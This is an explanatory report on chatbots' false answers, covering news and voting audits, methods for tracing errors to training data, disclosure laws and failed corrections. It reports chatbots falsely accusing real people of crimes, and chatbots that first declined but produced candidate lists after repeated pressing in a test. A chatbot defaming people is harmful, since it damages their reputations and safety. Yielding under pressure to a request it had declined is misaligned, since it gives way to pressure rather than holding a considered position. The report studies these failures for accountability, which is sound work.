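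NPR also put the questions to ordinary search engines, and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the story most of the time. Google objected that such questions are "rare" and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links. The objection about rarity also applies to NewsGuard's series, because both sets of questions test how chatbots handle falsehoods that people are already spreading, and are weak evidence of how they handle everyday questions.

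The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants in conditions closer to ordinary use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", in 14 languages. Journalists then reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, as DW (2025) reported.

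beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports significant problems in 45% of answers and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The 20% is the better figure for false answers, because the 45% also includes poor sourcing. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found significant problems in more than half of answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) reported improvement since then but warned that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

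### Audits of answers about voting

Mistakes about voting can cause people to lose their vote, and most of them do not begin with propaganda. NPR examined these mistakes in November 2026 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Its figures came from the same project that found the fake polls, for which the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products. The researchers took their main questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, choosing the most common ones.

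In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

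Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said the researchers had used its developer interface for part of the work, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Meta made a general statement about its spending on safety.

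OpenAI objected to a different test, in which NPR posed as voters and pressed five chatbots to suggest candidates. All five declined at first, but four produced lists after two or three prompts. OpenAI said the experiment was designed to elicit such a response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. SpaceX, which now runs Grok, did not reply to NPR. Anthropic said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, so instructions can also be used to correct a chatbot's answers.

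The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found a similar error rate using its own questions. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni consulted election officials and wrote 15 practical questions for each of ten US states. In June 2026 they put these to six models with web search switched on and checked the answers against official sources. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 13.9% in the other project. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need. The headline figure of 29% includes both groups.

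ISD chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or disputes, so its rates are probably higher than the national average. It also asked each question only once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces. Still, the results suggest that resisting propaganda and giving correct practical information are separate abilities. When ISD asked leading questions about disputed claims, such as fraud in postal voting, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time in English.

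Performance was worse in Spanish, where the share of accurate and complete answers to the practical questions fell from 71% to 55%. In October, Gardner found that in three states the products gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Other projects report very different rates. The evaluation company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Gardner reports at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of answers, counting all of that project's questions. Some of the gap may come from stricter marking, and some may come from the questions, since it is easier to say who is leading a race than to answer questions about a candidate's record.

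These audits measure errors but don't establish their causes. In ISD's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro used information from past elections in 20% of its English answers, even though it could search the web. An old page in the search results or an old fact stored in the model could produce the same wrong deadline. Citations did not show which was responsible, because de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the kinds of source a model cited and the accuracy of its answers.

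## Tracing a false answer to the data behind it

A web page in the training data caused a false answer if the model would have answered differently without that page. The direct test is to retrain the model without the page, with everything else unchanged, and ask the question again. The poisoning experiments reversed this test by adding suspect text.

### Retraining without the suspect text

In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran the removal test on true facts, such as capitals and birthplaces. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two halves appeared together in at least ten sentences. The model got 20.5% of them right in all three wordings of the question. They then deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact the model had learned, and sentences that mentioned only one half if that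 name was fairly rare. A second model, trained on the remaining text, scored only 3.2 points lower.

The second model lost 261 facts but gained others. With "Warsaw" gone from much of the text, for example, it had one fewer wrong answer to choose from when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. These figures imply that the first model knew about 660 facts and that the second still got about 400 of them right. The deletions may have missed some wordings of these facts, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones. A false answer could likewise survive the removal of its apparent source.

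If fifty pages make the same false claim, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even though together they cause the false answer, so the test has to remove the whole group. Two models trained on the same text in a different order can also give different answers, so a fair comparison needs several training runs with the pages and several without them. Sindlinger and colleagues could run only one of each. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking the results by retraining took about 5,700 hours of processor time. No developer is likely to retrain a leading commercial model several times to explain one answer.

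### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions use the finished model to estimate what removing a document would have done. For a training document z and a question with its false answer z′, the score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss on a text, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. The gradient, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the loss. It is a table of how each of those slopes, averaged over the training data, changes as each parameter changes.

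The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, where the gradients from all n documents cancel out. Removing z leaves an imbalance of ∇L(z)/n, and the parameters shift by H⁻¹∇L(z)/n to restore the balance. Multiplying that shift by ∇L(z′) gives the change in the loss on the false answer. The score leaves out the 1/n, which is the same for every document. A large positive score means the false answer would have been less probable without the document.

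Suppose a model had a single parameter, with a curvature of 4 and slopes of 2 for the document and 6 for the answer. The score would be 6 × 2 / 4 = 3. With a million training documents, removing this one would raise the loss on the answer by about three millionths. If the two slopes had opposite signs, the score would be negative, meaning that training on the document had made the false answer less likely.

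This calculation is enormous for real models. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers replace it with rough approximations. They also need a gradient for every document. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated that ranking all the training data for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining itself, so they sampled 5 million documents instead. For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers. This let them cover all 365 million passages of the C4 web collection for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

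The assumption that training has reached a minimum of the loss usually fails, because developers stop training large models before the loss settles. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the standard fixes make the formula usable but move its estimate away from the effect of removing a document from the training data.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how poorly the approximations can perform. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When each fact had one document, a method called TRAK found it about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% of them, and the success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers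 added irrelevant documents worded like the question, TRAK's success rate fell almost to zero. A popular falsehood on the web presents both problems, because it appears in many versions and many unrelated pages resemble it.

Part of the failure comes from the loss function. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is (1 − p) times the gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)]. For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, this factor is only 0.01. So the more thoroughly a model has learned a false statement, the weaker the signal pointing to its source pages. When Yu and colleagues dropped this factor and scored only the most relevant tokens in each document, several methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents.

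Another approach starts from the answer. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model slightly towards and away from a text it has generated, then look for the training texts whose loss changes most. They report better results than earlier methods, but still call tracing an output to its data "a fundamental open problem".

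### What the most influential documents contain

The documents that most influence an answer often do not state it. Chang and colleagues searched C4 for the passages behind the correct answers to 5,415 factual questions. A keyword search put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the questions, compared with 51.5% for their influence method. When they trained the model for one more step on each of the top passages, those chosen by influence raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for those chosen by keywords.

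Many influential passages mention only one half of the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at facts that their Wikipedia model had learned but the retrained model had not. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, 19% contained both halves and 66% contained only one, such as a sentence about Paris that never mentions France. Sentences like these may simply make a name a more likely answer to any question.

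It is unclear whether this changes as models grow. Chang and colleagues found that the passages that influenced larger models stated the fact more often. Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 30% with a 35-billion-parameter model. Their result is weak evidence about size, because they asked each model 40 questions, only 16 of which were the same for both models, and their sample may have missed the documents that mattered.

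Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 questions that their model got wrong. In 28.5% of these cases, at least one of the ten most influential passages supported the model's answer, but many of those answers were actually correct. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, where the answer key said comedian. Only 7.1% of all the top passages supported the model's answer, and far more matched just part of the question. In one case the model gave English as the language of *Présent*, which is in French. One of the most influential passages was a web page that kept repeating a notice that the entry was available only in English and a few other languages, which a fact-checker would have had no reason to remove.

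Hadan and colleagues' one training-data incident also involved C4, so this test is unusually direct evidence about their claim. It suggests that most wrong answers to plain questions about people and places are guesses, which agrees with the research on rare facts. The test did not cover popular myths, which many pages do state.

### Searching the training text for the answer's words

When a model's training text is open, anyone can search it for the words of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

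The software first sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, like entries in a dictionary. To find the longest match starting at, say, the fifth word of an answer, it looks up where the text from that word onwards would fall in the sorted list. The longest match is always at one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup is enough. The software does this for every starting point at once, discards matches contained in longer ones, and keeps those that are longest and have the rarest words. It keeps about 23 matches for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many words they share with the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

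Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the answer. If a chatbot gets someone's birthday wrong, the words "was born on 12 March" will match pages about many other people, none of which explains the mistake. The search can also miss a real source, because a model may have learned a falsehood from paraphrases that share no long phrase with its answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar failure with code. After the researchers renamed the variables in longer snippets, OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

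A match shows that a claim was in the training text, so researchers can retrain the model without that text and test whether the false answer persists. But outsiders can't search the training text of most commercial models, because they don't have access to it.

### Logs of what a chatbot fetched

A false answer that came from a web search is much easier to trace if the company kept a log. The log can list the search terms, the pages returned and the passages copied into the model's input. An investigator can then remove a suspect page, leave the rest of the input unchanged and ask the question again as often as necessary. This is the same counterfactual test as retraining, but it requires only a few chatbot answers. The log alone is weaker evidence, because the model might have given the same false answer without the page.

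In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and system documentation and give them to investigators on request. Sidhu and colleagues would add records of changes made after release and of who approved them, which would help trace errors caused by a new instruction. They also note that logging users' data raises privacy concerns, since anonymised records can sometimes be traced back to people.

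### What an incident coder can rule out

People who classify public incidents by cause rarely have any of this evidence. For *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), Pittaras and McGregor had experts label 41 entries in the AI Incident Database and mark each label as "known" or "potential". About 51% were only potential. The share was probably higher for technical causes, because the total includes labels for what a system was meant to do, which is nearly always known. Their method also lets experts consult the labels on similar past incidents, which is sensible but could lead them to repeat an early guess.

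The case of the chatbot that accused a German journalist of crimes shows how little a coder can settle from news reports.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that could rule it out | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked a leading question | The exact wording of the question | Reporters, sometimes |
| Someone faked the answer | Other people getting the same answer | Reporters, often |
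| A web page made the false accusation | The training text and the pages fetched | The developer |
| Pretraining linked the name in accurate court reports to the crimes | Retraining without those reports | The developer |
| The chatbot fetched accurate court reports and garbled them | The retrieval log | The developer or deployer |
| Fine-tuning rewarded confident answers | The model's answers before and after fine-tuning | The developer |
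| A standing instruction skewed the answer | The text of the instructions | The developer, unless it is public |

If the reporting is good, the coder can rule out a leading question and a fake. If a search of today's web finds no page accusing the journalist, the model is less likely to have copied a falsehood, though the page may have disappeared since training. The coder can't tell from a news report which of the two explanations based on accurate court reports is correct. Hadan and colleagues' label for the case, "AI misinterpretation", fits both.

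Coders can narrow the causes further when an error begins suddenly, as Grok's "white genocide" remarks did. Pretraining data alone could not easily explain a sudden change in a chatbot already in use, so the likely cause was something the company had just altered.

### What developers must disclose

The EU and California both require developers to publish information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary based on a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary includes the amount of data in broad ranges, the names of large public datasets, and general descriptions of licensed, user and synthetic data. For material collected by the developer's own crawlers, it also includes the collection dates and a list of the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small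 companies.

This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A list of domains is of some use. For a collection like C4, the top 10% would include the Russian broadcaster RT. But the list would not show which of RT's pages remained after filtering or how often the model was trained on them, and it would leave out millions of small sites.

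California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to the public since 2022. According to the text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses 12 points, none of which concerns accuracy. The points include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the data were collected, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them.

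The law does not define "high-level" and contains no compliance mechanism, the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). An article from another firm, ECJ, explains that legislators chose the phrase to replace a stricter requirement, a "description of each dataset", and that some developers may argue that a bare list of sources is enough. The state may still be able to punish violations under its general unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement.

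xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and would expose trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend it. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains, xAI had not identified its supposed secrets precisely enough. The ruling, excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), treated the summaries as commercial disclosures that help people decide whether to use or rely on a model.

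The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute describes a brief it filed supporting the law, arguing that the public needs to know more about how AI systems work. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a win for xAI could undo similar laws elsewhere.

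The training data summaries published so far are too general to be used to trace a false answer to its source. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for its various systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also lists only broad groups. Neither shows whether a particular page was in the training text.

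Collection dates could be the most useful item for an incident coder. If a false claim first appeared online after a model's data collection ended, the chatbot must have found it through a search or made it up. The coder can draw this conclusion only if the summary gives an end date for that model, and AB 2013 lets developers report that collection is ongoing.

In the journalist's case, an EU summary might show that the developer had crawled the newspaper's website, but it would not show whether the chatbot had learned the court reports in training or fetched them for that answer. Neither law requires the summary to include retrieval logs.

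## Why developers fail to correct false statements

Microsoft's Copilot accused the German journalist Martin Bernklau of crimes he had reported on, and he got the accusations removed once, for a few days. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Bernklau typed in his name and location to see how Copilot would present his articles, and Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on the widowed. Copilot also gave his address and phone number and, on request, a route to his home, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

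Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, which failed because no real person could count as the statements' author. An official from Bavaria's data protection authority then contacted Microsoft, and the accusations disappeared, but Copilot was producing them again a few days later. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported in May that Bernklau's attempt at legal action had initially failed.

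The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two similar complaints against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, was about ChatGPT repeatedly giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that this was impossible. It could block answers to prompts containing Schrems's name, but that would block all information about him. The complaint went from the Austrian regulator to the Irish one, because OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending around December 2025.

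The second complaint is about a far more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the answer reproduced in noyb's *Complaint* (2025), he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, though the answer gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly. OpenAI replied to his protest with a standard message. By the time noyb filed the complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when asked about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer. The Irish regulator took over this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in about November 2026.

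### Blocking a name

Four Canadian privacy regulators investigated how OpenAI handles requests to correct false statements about people, and published the results in May 2026 alongside the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI first checks that the information concerns the person complaining. It then tests whether the model produces the false statement and decides, case by case, whether to act. It may try to fine-tune the model. If that fails, it adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist. Software checks each question and answer against this list and blocks the answer if it finds a match.

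A blocklist can take effect quickly because it leaves the model unchanged, but it matches only names, so it also blocks answers about other people with the same name. In November 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also stopped at the names of Jonathan Turley, a law professor it had falsely accused of sexual harassment, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had wrongly described as guilty of bribery. A blocklist can also miss a misspelt name or a description such as "the court reporter from Tübingen", and it works only in products that use it.

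People with common names may be unable to get false statements about them blocked. OpenAI told the regulators that it acts only when it can tie the information to the person asking, for example through an email address. It gave no figures on how often it can do so. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that blocking may sometimes be the only alternative to correction, but found that requiring this link left gaps.

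### Supplying correct pages

OpenAI's newer method for handling a request to correct false statements about a person can make the model more likely to search the web when somebody asks about them, so that the answer draws on current pages instead of its training data. This probably explains why the false story about Holmen stopped. Searching also gives users links to check.

The repair works only if the model runs a search, finds pages about the right person, and reads them correctly. Bernklau's case shows how the last step can fail. The articles about the trials were accurate, but the chatbot confused the reporter with the defendants, so heise online points out that supplying those articles as sources would not have corrected the mistake. A search for Bernklau today also finds headlines about the false accusation. They clear him, but they put his name beside the words "child molester", and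 that sort of association may have caused the original error.

### Editing the model's weights

Blocking and retrieval leave the false association inside the model. Researchers have tried to remove it by changing a small part of the model's weights, or parameters. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published the best-known method in 2022. It relies on the finding that certain layers of a language model behave somewhat like a lookup table. When the model processes the name of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, it forms a list of numbers, k, that acts as a key. Multiplying k by a table of weights, W, gives another list, Wk, which encodes what the model associates with the subject.

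To edit a fact, the researchers first search for a list v that would make the model give the new answer. They then change W so that the key leads to v. In its simplest form the update is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edit succeeds for that key. For any other key q, the output changes by the same correction multiplied by (kᵀq)/(kᵀk), a measure of how much the two keys overlap. If a reworded question produces a key with an overlap of 0.9, it gets 90% of the correction. A key with no overlap gets none, which is good if the question is about something else but bad if it is about a consequence of the edited fact. The published method adds a term that limits the change for keys that occur often.

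Suppose a developer edits a model so that the British prime minister is Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson. The model now answers "Rishi Sunak" when asked who the prime minister is, but it may still name Johnson's wife when asked who is married to the prime minister, because it can reach that answer through an association that the edit did not change. An edit that turned Bernklau from a convict into a court reporter could fail in the same way. A question about who was convicted in one of the trials does not contain his name, so the model would look up a different association and could still name him.

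In Meng and colleagues' own tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, editing made the new answer more likely than the old one in practically every case, and in about 96% of cases when they reworded the question. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested whether edited models could also answer questions that depended on the new fact and at least one other, like the one about the prime minister's spouse. After edits with a later version of the method, a 6-billion-parameter model recalled about 97% of the edited facts but correctly answered only about 8% of these chained questions, compared with about 43% of the corresponding questions before editing.

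Even the high scores on simple recall are partly due to lenient testing. Many tests gave the model the first words of the correct answer and checked only whether it continued correctly. In 2025 Wanli Yang, Fei Sun and colleagues let edited models write their own answers, as a chatbot does, and average success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. The methods failed almost completely after 1,000 edits in a row, which is not many for a service with hundreds of millions of users. All these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones. Most replaced true facts with false ones, because that makes it easy to see whether an edit has worked.

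### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning is a broader kind of weight change, meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text. In the simplest version, the developer collects the text to forget, F, and other text to keep, R, and trains the model to reduce

−L(F) + λL(R),

where L is the usual prediction loss and λ sets how much weight the kept text gets. Reducing −L(F) means raising the loss on F, so the model becomes worse at predicting it. The second term is there to protect everything else.

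A model trained to unlearn information can stop producing it while still retaining it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested for this by taking models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retraining them on some of those facts and asking about the others. The retraining restored 88% of the original accuracy on the other facts. This should not have happened if those facts had been removed, because they were unrelated to the ones used in retraining.

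Information that a model was trained to forget can return by accident. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget when their weights were stored at full precision, and 83% after rounding. Unlearning changes the weights only slightly, so rounding can cancel the changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.53 to 0.51 and the developer rounds to one decimal place, both values become 0.5.

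These results matter more for keeping dangerous information secret than for correcting false statements about people. Someone who wants to extract a dangerous recipe may have the skill to retrain a model, while a neighbour looking up Holmen will only type his name. For most victims of false answers, a repair that reliably suppresses the statement in ordinary use would be good enough. However, the statement could return unnoticed if the developer later compresses or retrains the model.

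Unlearning also requires a developer to identify the training text that the model should forget. A developer could collect the pages that repeat a popular myth, but there was probably no such page about Holmen, since nobody is known to have accused him before ChatGPT did. The model seems to have combined a few true details with the usual form of a crime report, and making it forget Norwegian murder trials would be far too large a change to correct one false story.

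Retraining from scratch without the offending pages is the only certain way to remove their influence, but it has the same limitation. The retrained model may also still give the same answer, as Sindlinger and colleagues' retrained model still got most of the deleted facts right.

In practice, developers retrain when they are ready to release a new model. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it removes people's verified details from future training runs, and that a new tool masks names, phone numbers and other personal information in its training data. It retired GPT-4 in April 2025, about two years after its release. Someone about whom GPT-4 produced a damaging falsehood in its first month could have waited two years for a model trained without the relevant text, with no assurance that the new model wouldn't produce other falsehoods about them.

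### Inability and reluctance

Hadan and colleagues count both failed and refused corrections among their incidents, and outsiders often cannot tell the two apart. Developers often do lack the ability to make corrections. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that the effect of any one document spreads across billions of weights through later training steps, and that it has no record of which data changed which weights. It also cannot look a person up in the training data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complainant who wanted a copy of all the personal data OpenAI had used for training. OpenAI answered that it had no index of people but could search for an email address, and it found no trace of the complainant's.

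Other limits could be removed with more engineering. In 2024 OpenAI said it could not block Schrems's wrong birthday without blocking everything about him. By 2026 it had told the Canadian regulators that it could block particular details about a public figure and leave the rest available. The earlier statement may have been true of OpenAI's software at the time, but the limit was not inherent to language models.

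Before anybody complained, OpenAI had also released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without measuring how accurate they were about people. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for such figures, OpenAI pointed to an outside study that put ChatGPT's hallucination rate at 3%, but the study had tested only how well it summarised documents. The regulators also cite an OpenAI co-founder's recollection that factuality had been the company's "biggest concern" before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI went ahead because limited tests suggested that the model was somewhat more factual than others already available. The company doesn't dispute the co-founder's statement, but objected to the regulators relying on it.

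A developer can reasonably refuse some requests. A politician might ask for a "correction" to a true report of a conviction, and agreeing would remove a fact that voters need. OpenAI says it may refuse to delete information about people with a large presence online, usually those with a Wikipedia page. The Canadian regulators did not get enough evidence to judge how well it makes this distinction. These reasons would not justify sending a standard reply to Holmen, who was not a public figure and was plainly not a murderer.

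### The accuracy duty in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires personal data to be accurate. Under Article 5(1)(d), an organisation must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Article 16 gives people a right to have errors about them corrected.

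OpenAI's terms warn that, because machine learning is "probabilistic", some output will not accurately reflect real people or facts. ChatGPT also displays a notice that it can make mistakes. The best argument for treating these warnings as a defence relies on the law's wording about purposes. If ChatGPT's purpose is to produce plausible text, and users know this, then a false sentence is a known limitation of the product rather than a faulty record. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) rejects this defence and argues that a company cannot spread false information and then cancel its legal duty with a small disclaimer.

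Regulators have mostly sided with noyb on warnings. A task force of European data protection authorities wrote in May 2024 that users are likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as fact, and that warnings help but do not satisfy the accuracy principle. The Canadian regulators applied a similar rule under their own law. They did not demand perfect accuracy, but pointed out that OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT not only to write wedding speeches but also to support decisions about jobs and housing. ChatGPT's warning was in small grey type at the bottom of the page, away from the answer. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when the investigators asked again.

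noyb and Hamburg's data protection authority disagree about whether blocking an answer is enough. noyb argues that the false data remain in the system and that the GDPR covers data a company keeps to itself as much as data it shares. The Hamburg authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, only numerical relations between fragments of words, so people can assert their rights over a chatbot's answers but not over the model. On that view, a block that worked would be a full correction. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, decided that each model needs its own assessment.

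The research on false answers partly supports each position. The unlearning experiments show that models hold retrievable facts about people. But a story that a model makes up in response to a question may not exist in the model beforehand, so there would be nothing to erase.

European enforcement has so far left the question open. Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. As one condition for lifting the ban, it required OpenAI to give people a way to correct or erase false data. It later fined OpenAI €15 million, but an Italian court struck down the fine. According to PPC Land, the court held that jurisdiction had passed to Ireland in February 2024, nine months before the regulator's decision. In Ireland, the complainant who asked for training data wrote in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied. OpenAI sent a further explanation. When the complainant did not reply in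 time to the Data Protection Commission's next letter, the commission recorded the matter as amicably resolved.

In the Canadian case, the federal regulator found that OpenAI had broken the rules on accuracy and correction with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It treated both matters as conditionally resolved because of the web search, the targeted blocking and the company's other promises. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy, because its law requires accuracy only when somebody uses the information to make a decision about a person.

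### Defamation suits

A person can also sue for defamation. In the United States, the claimant must generally show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault and caused harm. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it was true.

The first US ruling on these questions favoured the developer. In 2023 ChatGPT told Frederick Riehl, an editor at a website about guns, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge dismissed the case before trial. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings, had reason to doubt the answer and soon found that it was false. The judge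 also found that Walters had failed to show negligence, actual malice or any damage.

OpenAI's victory over Walters was narrow. Riehl never published the claim, and Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. The ruling therefore does not settle what a developer owes someone who has complained, as Bernklau and Holmen did, or whether it is liable when a reader believes a false answer. A company that keeps repeating an accusation after learning it is false would find it harder to deny fault.

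Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, brought a case closer to that situation. Meta's chatbot had falsely connected Starbuck with the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Starbuck told the company in August 2024 and sued in April 2025, alleging that the chatbot's voice feature had continued to make the false claims. A Meta executive apologised. The two sides settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. Because they settled, no court had to decide whether Meta's repairs were adequate. In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying that most of the claims concerned an early chatbot's errors, which it had dealt with in 2023.

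Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger claim than either man. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview had said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River alleges that the pages the Overview cited did not support this statement, and that customers cancelled contracts because of it. Those cancellations would be evidence of harm, which Walters lacked, and a private company would not normally have to prove actual malice. No US jury had decided a defamation claim over a chatbot's statement by the end of 2025.

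German civil courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after Grok falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received tax money. According to *German Court Holds Search Engines Liable for AI-Generated Errors* (2026), a Munich court decided in May 2026 that AI-written search summaries count as the operator's own statements. That ruling could help someone in Bernklau's position because, unlike his criminal complaint, a civil claim against a company does not need a human author. But not every claim over a false attribution will succeed. The same Munich court had earlier rejected a claim that OpenAI violated personality rights by attributing altered song lyrics to the wrong source, as PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) notes.

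### What newer models do better

Newer models make fewer false statements about people, mainly because they can search the web and more often answer "I don't know". On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about individuals without web access, the company's models averaged 41% accuracy. The best, GPT-4.5, reached 70%, though the other 30% may include refusals. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on longer answers instead, such as biographies of notable people. It reported that 3.7% of the reasoning version's factual claims in biographies were wrong without web search, and 1.0% with it. It also reported that, across its tests, this version made less than a fifth as many errors as the older o3 model.

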